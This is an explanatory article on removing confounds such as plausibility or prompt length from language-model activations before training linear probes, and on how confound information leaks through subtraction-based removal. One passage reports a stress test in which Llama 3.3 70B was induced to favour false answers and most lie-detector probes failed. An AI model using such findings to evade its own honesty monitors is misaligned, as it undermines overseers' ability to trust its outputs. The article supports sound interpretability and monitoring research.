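# Removing a confound from representations before training a probe, and how the confound leaks through

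## Probes, confounds and the idea of removing a confound first

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The list for one input at one layer is that input's representation, written X. In a small current model, X has a few thousand entries, and nothing indicates what each one means. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from X, such as whether a statement is true or whether a noun is the subject of its clause. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard method. The researcher runs labelled examples through a trained network, collects the representations at one layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. The network itself does not change.

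Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum, called the score, with a threshold. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible classifier can memorise surface patterns or learn to compute the property, in which case its success reveals less about the network.

It is harder to say what a probe's success shows. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken good accuracy as a sign of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable its information is, often without defining these terms. The probe may also be reading a property other than the target, T, which is the property it is meant to read. A confound, Z, is another property that is associated with T in the data and that the probe could read instead.

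### Two cases

Truth is confounded with plausibility, meaning the probability a language model gives to a piece of text, because true statements tend to be more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured this link in LLaMA-2-70B. Truth and log-probability correlated at 0.85 for statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", and at 0.95 for statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Adding "not" to the same statements changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89, because France is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on the statements without "not" could therefore read plausibility and appear to detect truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists style, topic and the frequency of a claim in the training text as other properties that correlate with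 truth.

The other case is a probe for whether a noun is a subject or an object. In English the subject usually comes before the verb and the object after it, so the probe could do well by using only the noun's position. It could also use the noun's meaning, since a chef is more likely than an onion to be the subject of "chop". Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained small nonlinear probes to tell subjects from objects in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. Average accuracy was high at every layer, but when they looked separately at nouns in unexpected roles, they found that the early layers mostly reflected the noun itself and that its role in the sentence could be read only in later layers.

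They then swapped the nouns, turning "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef", and in the higher layers the probes still got both versions right. The swap holds the words constant but not their positions, since the onion moves to the front when it becomes the subject. So they also tested sentences whose words they had shuffled locally, moving none more than two places, which keeps rough position but breaks the syntax. Accuracy on nouns in unexpected roles fell to about chance, so rough position was not enough. Exact position relative to the verb is harder to rule out, because it almost always matches grammatical role in ordinary English clauses. Separating the two requires a phrase like "the onion that the chef chopped", where the object comes first.

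Probes for whole sentence structures have a similar weakness. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied linear probes that map words to points, so that the distance between two points matches the number of links between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. The probes were more likely to link words that were close together in the sentence. Moving the verb three words away from its subject lowered accuracy by about 0.4, and in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big" the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". One likely cause is that most links in the training data join neighbouring words. The probes still did far better than a baseline that uses only the distance between words in the sentence, so they were using syntax as well as position.

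### Why accuracy cannot tell a clean probe from a mixed one

A mixture of that kind is easy to build by hand. Imagine a network with only two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones; the second is 1 for plausible statements and 0 for implausible ones. A researcher collects eight statements of four kinds:

| Kind of statement | How many | X | Score T | Score T + 0.5Z |
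|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true, plausible) | 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true, implausible) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false, plausible) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false, implausible) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Truth (T) and plausibility (Z) tend to go together in this sample, and their covariance measures how much. It is the mean, over all statements, of T's deviation from its average multiplied by Z's deviation from its average. Both averages are 0.5. Six statements contribute +0.25 each and two contribute −0.25 each, so the covariance is (6 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.125. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations, which are 0.5 each, gives a correlation of 0.5.

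The four true statements have an average representation, or class mean, of (1, 0.75), and the four false ones have a class mean of (0, 0.25). The difference between the two, (1, 0.5), can serve as the weights of a linear probe. These weights define a direction in the space of representations, and the probe's score measures how far along that direction an input lies. Marks and Tegmark used the difference of class means as a probe for truth and found that it generalised about as well as other kinds of probe. On the eight statements, the score is the first activation plus half the second, which is T + 0.5Z. The score depends on plausibility even though the researcher supplied no labels for it, because the true statements in the sample are more often plausible and so the class means differ in plausibility as well as truth.

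Researchers usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. They compute AUROC on held-out data, which wasn't used to fit the probe, because a representation often has more activations than the training set has examples. A linear classifier can then separate the training examples perfectly under almost any labels, even random ones.

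The clean score T and the mixed score T + 0.5Z both have an AUROC of 1. Klein (2026) gives the general argument in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. As long as the weight on the confound is below 1, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example scores less than 1, whatever the value of Z. But the two scores behave differently on "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in France", which are both false and differ only in plausibility. From the first sentence to the second, the clean score stays at 0, while the mixed score rises to 0.5, half the distance between false and true.

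AUROC can stay high even for much worse mixtures. A score of T + 2Z, which weights plausibility twice as heavily as truth, still has an AUROC of 0.94 on the eight statements. Plausibility alone has an AUROC of 0.75. This is the confound-only baseline, the AUROC of a model that predicts the target only from the confound's value. Testing on held-out examples doesn't expose the problem, because they normally come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same correlation.

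Data with the correlation reversed are more revealing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train chat models to be honest, which makes true answers more likely than false ones. To reverse this, they gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, until the model assigned a higher probability to a false answer to the next question than to the true one. Three probes from earlier work still had AUROCs above 0.98. The others ranged from 0.791 down to 0.399, which is below chance. Two of those three had been trained on plain and negated statements together, which fits what negation does to the correlation. Still, a perfect result on reversed data does not prove that a probe is free of the confound. T + 0.5Z would also pass, because the test catches only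 probes in which the confound outweighs the target.

Whether a probe mixes the target with the confound depends on how it is fitted and on how clearly the network encodes the target. In the eight-statement example, the first activation separates true from false without error, so a different fitting method, such as logistic regression, could use T alone. Real activations are noisy. When noise obscures the target, the confound provides extra evidence about the label, so training for accuracy favors a probe that uses it.

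Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how strong the correlation has to be before this does damage. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar, each with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and then raised the share of sentences that were both positive and about science until the two labels reached a chosen correlation. They trained logistic-regression probes on these sentences for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested the probes on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. They evaluated each probe by the correlation between its score and the true label, which can pick up mixing that AUROC misses. For example, on balanced, uncorrelated data, T + 0.5Z has an AUROC of 1 but correlates with T at only 0.89.

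With uncorrelated training data, each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. The results held steady up to a training correlation of 0.5, then worsened. When Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice, performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the two concepts always vary together in the data, so no method can separate them without further assumptions.

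The threshold of 0.5 probably overstates how much correlation probes in general can tolerate. The sentences came from templates and the concepts were almost perfectly readable, so a probe had little to gain from a companion concept. The correlations of 0.85 and 0.95 between truth and log-probability are well above the level at which even these probes began to degrade.

### Removing the confound first

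The cleanest remedy is to collect data in which the target and confound are uncorrelated. This is often impossible, or the data already exist. Researchers then try to remove the confound from the representation before training the probe. This removal is called residualising.

Removing the confound first works perfectly in the two-activation example. Projecting out a direction deletes the part of every representation that lies along it. For a direction u of length 1, X becomes X − (X·u)u, where X·u is how far X extends along u. Plausibility lies along the second activation, so projecting it out sets that activation to zero. The class means become (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the difference-of-means probe is now T alone. In a real network, no one knows beforehand of an axis that holds only the confound, so the researcher has to use the same correlated data to estimate what to remove. The procedure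 has four steps.

1. Label the confound: record Z for each example, such as the log-probability of the statement or the position of the word.
2. Fit the removal on the training data alone. Subtraction uses a regression that predicts each activation from Z. Projection uses a fixed linear map that deletes the directions related to Z.
3. Apply the fitted removal to all the data, training and held-out alike. Subtraction needs the value of Z for every example at this point; projection does not.
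4. Train the target probe on what remains of the training data, and test it on what remains of the held-out data.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives a textbook example of subtraction. A probe predicted whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task at the first attempt, using the model's representation of the prompt before it had written any code. The confound was prompt length, which partly predicts success by itself. For each of 50 random splits of the 444 tasks, Di Cicco regressed all 2,560 activations on prompt length in the training set and subtracted the predictions from both the training and test sets. The AUROC was 0.881 for the raw probe, 0.842 for the residualised one and 0.657 for prompt length alone. Di Cicco concludes that residualising separates what length can account for from what is "genuinely the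 representation's own".

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) took the projection route, with a probe that tells specious claims about research methods from plausible ones. The specious claims were shorter, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.81. With the length direction projected out, the probe's average result when it moved from one subject area to another fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the paper concludes that the representation carries substantial information "beyond prompt length". (The 0.81 comes from tests within subject areas, so it is not a fair yardstick for the 0.79.)

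Both studies make the usual inference that if a probe is still accurate after the confound is removed, the network represents the target separately from the confound. This inference relies on two assumptions.

One is that the removal was complete, leaving nothing about the confound for the probe to use. A linear regression on prompt length removes only what a straight line in length can predict, but a network may also encode length nonlinearly. Di Cicco tried nonlinear models, including a random forest and a small neural network, but gave them prompt length as their only input, and none beat 0.657. This is good evidence that length has no hidden nonlinear relation to success, but it doesn't show how much information about length remains in the residualised activations. The label in step 1 may also not capture the whole confound. If a researcher records a word's position by counting from the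 start of the sentence, the removal can leave the word's distance from the verb in X.

The other premise is that the probe's remaining performance does not depend on the confound. An AUROC of 0.842 cannot establish this, just as an AUROC of 1 would not be enough to distinguish T from T + 0.5Z. Scoring far above the confound-only baseline does not establish it either, because a probe that uses a real trace of the target plus some leftover length information would also score above the baseline. Leakage is confound information that stays in the residualised representation, or enters it through the removal itself, and then affects the target probe. Detecting it requires a comparison in which Z changes and T does not.

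## Subtracting what the confound predicts

Suppose an activation tends to rise by 0.002 for every extra token in a prompt (a token is a word or part of a word). A prompt 300 tokens longer than average should then have an activation about 0.6 above average. Subtracting 0.6 leaves the part of the activation that length does not account for. The method corrects every activation in the representation this way.

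For a single confound, the formula is

X′ = X − B(Z − Z̄), where B = Cov(X, Z) / Var(Z).

X′ is the residualised representation, Z̄ is the average of Z, and Var(Z) is its variance. For each activation, B contains the slope of the least-squares line that predicts the activation from Z. With several confounds, Z becomes a vector, Var(Z) becomes their covariance matrix, and multiplying by the inverse of that matrix replaces dividing by the variance.

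The researcher computes B and Z̄ from the training examples alone, then subtracts B(Z − Z̄) from every training and test example, using that example's own value of Z.

For each of the eight statements about Paris, the first activation equals truth (T) and the second equals plausibility (Z). Half of the statements are plausible, so Z̄ is 0.5 and Var(Z) is 0.25. The first activation has a covariance of 0.125 with Z, so its slope is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5. The second activation is Z itself, so its slope is 1, and B is (0.5, 1). Z − Z̄ is 0.5 for plausible statements and −0.5 for implausible ones, so we subtract half of B from the activations of plausible statements and add half of B to those of implausible ones.

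| Kind of statement | How many | X | B(Z − Z̄) | X′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, plausible | 3 | (1, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| True, implausible | 1 | (1, 0) | (−0.25, −0.5) | (1.25, 0.5) |
| False, plausible | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| False, implausible | 3 | (0, 0) | (−0.25, −0.5) | (0.25, 0.5) |

The second activation is now 0.5 for every statement, so it carries no information. The first averages 0.5 over the plausible statements and also over the implausible ones, so its covariance with Z is zero. It still separates true from false perfectly, but its value, which used to depend only on truth, now also differs between plausible and implausible statements with the same truth value. Regressing on Z alters an activation whether it encodes plausibility or something correlated with plausibility.

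### The same weights as an ordinary regression

Economists and social scientists usually control for a variable by adding it to the regression as an extra predictor instead. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem connects the two approaches. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a version for least-squares regression with several predictors. If one predictor is regressed on all the others, and the outcome is then regressed on the residual alone, the resulting coefficient is the same as that predictor's coefficient in the full regression. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result to the statistician Yule in 1907, and notes that it is pure linear algebra, with no assumptions about how the data arose. The theorem therefore applies to activations too.

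A probe fit by least squares on X and Z together puts the same weights, w, on the activations as a probe fit on X′ alone. The two probes differ only in their weight on Z. The joint probe gives Z the weight that best helps predict the target. The residual probe's score is w·X′, which equals w·X − (w·B)(Z − Z̄), so its weight on Z is the one that makes the score uncorrelated with Z. Because Z is an input to both scores, the network's representation alone does not determine the probe's output, even after subtraction.

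The two probes can perform differently, as the eight statements show. (The second activation is a copy of Z, so it can be ignored here.) Least squares on the first activation and Z together gives weights of 1 and 0, and the score explains all of the variance in T. On the residualised first activation, the weight is again 1, but the score is now T − 0.5Z plus a constant, which explains only 75% of the variance. Plausibility by itself explains the missing 25%, since its correlation with truth is 0.5 and 0.5² is 0.25. On the data used for fitting, these two shares always add up to what the representation and Z explain together, because the residuals are uncorrelated with Z. Subtraction therefore attributes to the confound all the variance that the confound and the representation could both explain.

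Because of this difference, researchers who want to know what a probe reads do not simply add Z as a predictor. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) makes this argument for classifiers trained on brain scans, which raise the same problem as probes trained on activations. Adding the confound as a predictor adjusts the other weights for it, but researchers judge these classifiers by their accuracy. An extra predictor that correlates with the target can only improve the fit, and researchers can't tell from a single accuracy figure which predictor was responsible.

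The theorem is exact only for plain least squares, which few probes use. When a representation has more activations than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. The equality then holds only if the penalty excludes the weight on Z. The theorem has no exact equivalent for logistic regression. For most published probes, it is therefore only a guide to what subtraction does.

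According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, residualising the predictor in a regression is crucial, while residualising the outcome as well makes no difference to the coefficient. Residualising only the outcome is a different procedure, which Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) used in *Molecules Meet Language*. They studied a network trained on molecules written as strings of symbols, and looked for directions in its representations that correspond to chemical properties. Their confounds were four features of the string: its length, the number of branch symbols, the number of ring symbols, and how varied the symbols were. They predicted each property's value from these features, subtracted the prediction, and tested whether a linear probe could predict the remainder from the unaltered representation.

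A probe of this kind can still rely on the confound. In the eight statements, the residualised target is T − 0.5(Z − 0.5), and a probe on the raw activations predicts it perfectly with weights of 1 on T and −0.5 on Z. The probe has to use plausibility because the subtraction made the target depend on it. Elabid and colleagues used the residualised values only to shortlist properties. They then moved representations along the directions from their probes, had the network turn the results back into molecules, and measured the properties of those molecules. Those measurements are much stronger evidence about a direction than the probe's fit to a residualised target.

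### Oracle LEACE

Subtraction also changes the representation as little as possible. EleutherAI's technical post *Oracle LEACE* shows that, of all the edits that leave X with zero covariance with Z, the formula above, X − B(Z − Z̄), makes the smallest average squared change.

The proof can treat each activation separately, because each must have zero covariance with Z and meeting this requirement for one doesn't affect the others. Subtracting an activation's average from its values across all examples gives one vector, and doing the same for Z gives another. These two vectors are at right angles exactly when the activation and Z have zero covariance. The vector nearest to the activation's vector that is at right angles to Z's vector is found by subtracting the activation vector's projection onto the line through Z's vector. The result is the residual from a least-squares regression on Z,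 and adding the activation's average back gives the formula.

When the confound has only two values, B is the difference between the two groups' mean representations. In the example, plausible statements have a mean of (0.75, 1) and implausible ones have a mean of (0.25, 0), so B is (0.5, 1), as before.

Zero covariance is a useful goal because it can prevent linear classifiers from predicting the confound. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of the same name (short for least-squares concept erasure), covers confounds that are categories, such as topic. It proves that the covariance is zero exactly when all the categories have the same mean representation, which happens exactly when no linear classifier can predict the category better than a constant guess. This condition is called linear guardedness. For a numerical confound like length, zero covariance guarantees only that no linear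 regression on X′ predicts length better than the average length does. A linear classifier might still separate medium-length prompts from very short and very long ones.

Oracle LEACE is called "oracle" because it needs the true value of Z for every example, including test examples and any later input. This is a serious obstacle if Z is a human rating of how plausible a statement sounds, because someone would have to rate each new statement before a truth probe could score it, but it is easy if Z is prompt length, which requires only counting tokens. Standard LEACE avoids this requirement by using a fixed projection. Oracle LEACE makes a smaller edit, but EleutherAI warns that an edit that depends on Z can add nonlinear information about Z.

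### Keeping test data out of the regression

Residualising the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets can push a probe's accuracy below chance, even though the regression never uses the target.

The cause is easiest to see when the confound Z and the target T are identical. Suppose an activation is 5 and 3 for two true statements and 2 for each of two false ones. Over the whole dataset, the slope is the difference between the group averages, 4 − 2 = 2. Subtraction turns the true values into 4 and 2 and both false values into 3. If we train a probe on the first true statement and one of the false ones, it learns that high means true, because 4 is higher than 3. In the other pair, the true statement has the lower value, 2 against 3, so the probe ranks them the wrong way round. If we swap the training and test pairs, the probe learns the opposite rule and again fails on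 the test pair. Subtraction makes the true and false averages equal over the whole dataset, so any difference between them in the training half is reversed in the test half.

Fitting the regression on only the training pair prevents this. The slope becomes 5 − 2 = 3 and both training residuals are 3.5, so the probe can do no better than chance. This is the right outcome when the target and the confound are the same.

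Snoek and colleagues found the reversal in real data when they tried to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset at once, performance fell significantly below chance in every analysis of white matter and in some analyses of grey matter. When they instead fitted the regression on only the training data in each round of cross-validation, performance was lower than without any control but above chance in every analysis.

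They then simulated features that had no relation to the target, so a correct procedure should score 50%. With whole-dataset residualising, accuracy fell as they added features and as they strengthened the correlation between the confound and the target. It reached 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. With fold-wise fitting, accuracy stayed at chance throughout.

The effect can be much milder. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test from patterns of connection between brain regions. They used four datasets, with 424 to 7,969 people in each analysis, and their confounds were head motion, sex and age. Fitting the confound regression on training and test data together lowered the correlation between predicted and true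 values by between 0 and 0.09. The largest drop was for the reasoning test in the smallest sample, where the correlation had been 0.30. Fitting the regression this way was the only mistake they tested that consistently made predictions look worse than they were, while several others, such as choosing features using the test data, made them look better.

A probing study with a few hundred examples and thousands of activations is closer to the simulations of Snoek and colleagues than to the largest of these datasets. Because the error lowers performance, the danger is a false negative, where a researcher sees accuracy collapse after residualising and wrongly concludes that the probe read only the confound. The error will not usually make a probe that does read only the confound look good. Snoek and colleagues suspect this has already happened to researchers. In a 2013 brain-imaging study, Todd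 and colleagues could no longer decode which rule a person was following once they had removed reaction time from the whole dataset. A year later, Woolgar and colleagues controlled for reaction time another way and found that the rule was widely decodable.

Removing examples until the target and the confound are no longer correlated has the opposite fault, because it can inflate the classifier's performance. When Snoek and colleagues did this, they lost 40 to 46% of their participants, yet the classifier often did better than it had with no control for the confound. The participants they removed were disproportionately those who were hard to classify.

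### Prompt length and code correctness

Di Cicco refitted the regression on every training set, so this reversal cannot explain the results for Qwen3-4B's coding tasks. The 444 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems graded easy, medium and hard, and the model solved 178 of them at the first attempt. Each of the 50 random splits used 80% of the tasks, or about 355, for training. Because there were far more activations (2,560) than training tasks, Di Cicco compressed the activations into a smaller set of combinations that kept 95% of their variance, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Di Cicco also used only training data to choose the layer from the last eight of the model's 36.

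| What the probe or model received | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw representation | 0.881 |
| Representation with prompt length subtracted | 0.842 |
| Prompt length, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, small neural network | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Prompt length, random forest | 0.642 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.008 to 0.015 on either side of these averages. They reflect only the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks, so they understate how much the averages could change with new tasks.

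The residualised probe uses something besides length. If its score depended on length alone, it could not rank the tasks better than the best function of length. The four models in the table are different ways of searching for that function, and with only one input they are unlikely to have missed one that would improve the ranking by another 0.185.

Leftover length information could still contribute to the residualised probe's AUROC of 0.842. A rough estimate of its contribution assumes that the scores of solved and unsolved tasks follow normal curves of equal width, and that length provides evidence independent of everything else the probe uses. Under these assumptions, even if the probe still had all the information in length, removing that information would lower the AUROC only to about 0.82, so it is a minor part of the result. The effect could be larger if the two sources of evidence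 interact.

Subtraction removes everything in the activations that varies linearly with length, including any genuine sign of success that is more common at some lengths than others. The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 therefore does not measure how much the raw probe relied on length.

Task difficulty is a more serious rival explanation, and Di Cicco did not control for it. The model fails more often on hard problems, and prompt length may predict failure mainly because hard problems tend to take longer to describe. Subtracting length removes only the part of difficulty that varies linearly with the number of tokens. The residualised representation of a short but hard problem still encodes its difficulty, so a probe could score well by detecting hard problems, without using any information about the code the model was going to write.

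Whether that is a flaw depends on what the probe is for. Snoek and colleagues write that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". Difficulty is useful information to someone who only wants to know which tasks the model will probably fail, but it confounds the claim that the model represents the correctness of code it has not yet written. Since LiveCodeBench grades its tasks by difficulty, a simple check is to test the probe on only easy tasks, or only hard ones. A probe that reads only the difficulty grade would fall to chance on such a test.

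## How subtraction can add confound information

Subtraction can make the confound easier to predict. The formula uses each example's own value of Z, so X′ depends on the confound directly as well as through the network. Zero covariance rules out only a linear relation between X′ and Z, so a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, may still find a nonlinear one.

For example, suppose a feature is 1 for statements that contain a comma and 0 for the rest. Suppose also that 51 of 100 plausible statements and 50 of 100 implausible ones contain a comma. The feature is almost useless for predicting plausibility, since guessing "plausible" whenever there is a comma and "implausible" otherwise is right for only 101 of the 200 statements. The group means are 0.51 and 0.50, so B is 0.01. Subtraction lowers the feature by 0.005 for plausible statements and raises it by 0.005 for implausible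 ones.

| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | −0.005 (49 statements) | 0.995 (51 statements) |
| Implausible | 0.005 (50 statements) | 1.005 (50 statements) |

The feature now has four values, and each occurs in only one group. A decision tree, which classifies examples by a series of yes-or-no cuts, can identify plausibility without error using three. The rule works as well on held-out statements, because subtracting with the same B and each statement's own Z produces the same four values. This happens because of a difference of one statement between the groups. If the means were exactly equal, B would be zero and subtraction would change nothing.

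Logistic regression on this feature learns nothing about plausibility, because the weight that minimises its training loss is zero when the group means are equal. Yet a single threshold that labels statements with negative values plausible and all others implausible is right 74.5% of the time. Linear guardedness therefore guarantees that a linear probe can't use the feature to reduce this kind of training loss, but it doesn't guarantee low accuracy.

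### Edits that do not use Z

A projection cannot add information about Z to new data in this way. Once fitted, it is a fixed function of X, and by the data-processing inequality, no function of X alone can carry more information about Z than X does. This guarantee does not cover the training examples, because their values of Z helped determine the projection. EleutherAI cite the inequality as the reason to prefer standard LEACE to the oracle version when training a deep network on the result.

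As a compromise, EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* replaces Z in the subtraction with the average of Z among inputs that have the same representation, and adjusts B to match. The edit then depends only on X. On the comma feature, it would give every statement the same value, since no other function of the feature has equal averages in the two groups. In a real network, the average of Z is hard to estimate from thousands of activations. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to estimate it if enough data are available.

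### How large the effect can be

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, tested an extreme case in which the target serves as its own confound. Removing everything related to the target should leave a classifier with nothing to use. They predicted whether bank customers would sign up for a term deposit, using a decision tree at most two levels deep, and fitted the regression on the training data alone. The AUROC on held-out customers was 0.75 with the original features and 0.98 after subtraction, although the features had barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions.

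Subtraction can also improve performance legitimately, by removing variation that hid a real signal. To rule this out, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroyed its relation to the target, and repeated the analysis. The AUROC was 0.52 without subtraction and 0.98 with it. In the journal version (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023), the values are 0.48 and 0.99. Since the shuffled features held no signal, the information must have come from the subtraction.

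In the same comparison on ten public datasets, subtracting the target improved the predictions of decision trees on eight, of random forests (which average many trees) and small neural networks on seven, and of support vector machines with curved boundaries on five. Logistic regression got worse, which is the effect that subtracting the target should have.

These figures show the worst case, because subtracting the target from the test examples puts the answers into the features. Hamdan and colleagues therefore also simulated confounds whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Subtracting these confounds improved random forests' performance on five of the ten datasets for at least one strength of correlation, and stronger correlations produced larger gains. With shuffled features, where any above-chance performance is suspect, the forests beat chance on nine datasets.

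Two properties of the features made them prone to leakage. One was limited precision, as with the comma. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage from a binary feature that was perfectly balanced between the two classes, but after they swapped two of its values in each fold of the data, the AUROC was 1.00 with subtraction and 0.52 without. They found a similar effect from rounding when they tried to predict random numbers from an unrelated feature. They measured success by R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains, which is negative when the model does worse than always guessing the average. With the unrounded feature, R² was −1.03 after subtracting the target. When they rounded the feature to one decimal place first, subtraction raised R² from −0.08 to 0.70. A rounded feature can only have values like 1.3 or 1.4, so after subtraction a value like 1.312 reveals how much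 the regression took away, and therefore Z.

The other property is a skewed or otherwise irregular distribution. Subtraction gives the groups the same mean, but their distributions can still have different shapes or edges. A random forest reached an R² of 0.23 with 100 skewed random features after subtraction of the target, compared with −0.04 with 100 normally distributed features. The effect grew with the number of features because a forest can combine many weak traces of the confound.

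In the most realistic case, Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 features of recorded speech to distinguish people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls in a sample of 126 people. Depression often accompanies ADHD, and depression scores correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, so a researcher would want to remove the influence of depression.

| What the random forest received | AUROC |
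|---|---|
| Original speech features | 0.71 |
| After subtracting age, sex, education and depression score | 0.86 |
| After subtracting depression score only | 0.91 |
| Shuffled features, after subtracting depression score | 0.84 |
| Only the values that the regression predicts from depression score | 0.84 |

In the last two rows, the forest did as well with shuffled features as with the depression score alone, so subtraction had apparently put nearly all of the score's useful information into the features. A clinician using the 0.91 model could mistake depression for ADHD. Hamdan and colleagues attribute the result to skewed distributions. Rounding could not explain it, because the features were continuous.

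A later study from an overlapping group, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern. It used 264 speech features from 231 healthy people to predict results on tests of attention, memory and mental flexibility. The best predictions were for completion times on the two parts of the Trail Making Test, in which people join numbered circles in order. Subtracting age, sex and education improved both predictions. The researchers then shuffled the features 1,000 times. For the first part, the real features gave an R² of 0.26, but 20% of the shuffled sets did at least as well. For the second part, the real features gave an R² of 0.21 and only 1.7% of the shuffled sets did at least as well, so speech probably contributed something to that prediction. No independent group appears to have repeated Hamdan and colleagues'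 experiments.

### Two tests for added information

The shuffled-feature test follows directly from these experiments. For a probe, it works like this:

1. Keep each example's target and confound together, but assign the representations to examples at random.
2. Train the probe on the shuffled representations without subtraction, and check that it scores at chance on held-out data.
3. Fit the subtraction on the shuffled training data, apply it to the training and held-out data, and train the same kind of probe again.
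4. Repeat with many random shuffles. If the scores in step 3 are consistently above chance, subtraction is adding confound information that the probe can use.

Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature separately. Shuffling whole representations suits neural networks better because it preserves the correlations among activations. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023), a review from the same research group, also recommends shuffling as a check.

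The shuffling test can miss leakage. In one simulation, a feature formed two clusters in one confound group and a single cluster in the other. Subtraction moved the single cluster into the gap between the two, where a decision tree could easily isolate it, and R² rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Knowing the confound exactly would have given about 0.50. But shuffling mixed the groups, which destroyed the clusters, and R² on the shuffled feature was −0.01. When Hamdan and colleagues shuffled only among examples with the same confound value, the rise from 0.29 to 0.42 reappeared. In this variant, the score before subtraction is the right comparison because the shuffled feature still carries information about the confound. With a continuous confound, a researcher would first have to group examples with similar values.

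The confound-predicted-feature test uses the part of the activations that subtraction removes. The researcher fits a regression that predicts the activations from Z, then trains a probe on those predictions alone. Hamdan and colleagues argued that if removal had only removed noise, this part should predict the target less well than the original features do. In the bank example it had an AUROC of 1.0, against 0.75 for the original features, which they took as direct evidence of leakage. With the weaker simulated confounds, it predicted the target better than the original features did on three of the ten datasets.

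This test is much less convincing. With a single confound, the predicted activations are Z multiplied by the slopes in B, so the test measures the confound-only baseline. When the target itself is used as the confound, a perfect score is guaranteed unless every slope is zero. Even the 100 normally distributed features would fail the test, although subtraction leaked nothing through them, because their slopes would differ slightly from zero by chance. A confound can predict the target better than the activations do even when it has not entered the residuals. The journal version of *Confound-leakage* leaves this test out of its recommended steps and warns that no known procedure can definitively rule out leakage.

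### Activations and the choice of probe

For linear probes on network activations, added information is a minor concern. Di Cicco's probe for code correctness was linear and did worse after subtraction, so added information is unlikely to explain its remaining success. But subtraction fully protects a linear probe only on the data used to fit the regression. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) took activations from two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and subtracted the part predicted by labels for phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. A linear probe then identified phonemes much less accurately, but still better than chance. A mismatch between the data for the regression and the data for the probe could explain this. In the best layers, a probe for whole words was still more than 90% accurate after the subtraction.

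Nonlinear probes are more vulnerable to this problem. EleutherAI report that in preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE, which is the same subtraction, often extracted the removed concept better than networks trained on the original data. They suspect that the method is safer for editing activations inside a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces that subtraction leaves. A probe can adapt to those traces because it is trained on the edited activations.

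The closest published experiment used images. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) edited each image according to its class so that all classes had the same averages, variances and covariances. They then trained networks to predict the class and measured difficulty by description length, which is low when a network reaches a low error from few examples. The edit was designed to hide the classes, but it made them far easier for ConvNeXt, a modern image network, to learn, reducing description length from 5.09 to 1.67. Standard LEACE, which doesn't use an image's class, left it at 5.20. The classes were generally harder for simple networks to learn from the edited images, although simple networks with two or three layers exploited the edit on one of the three datasets.

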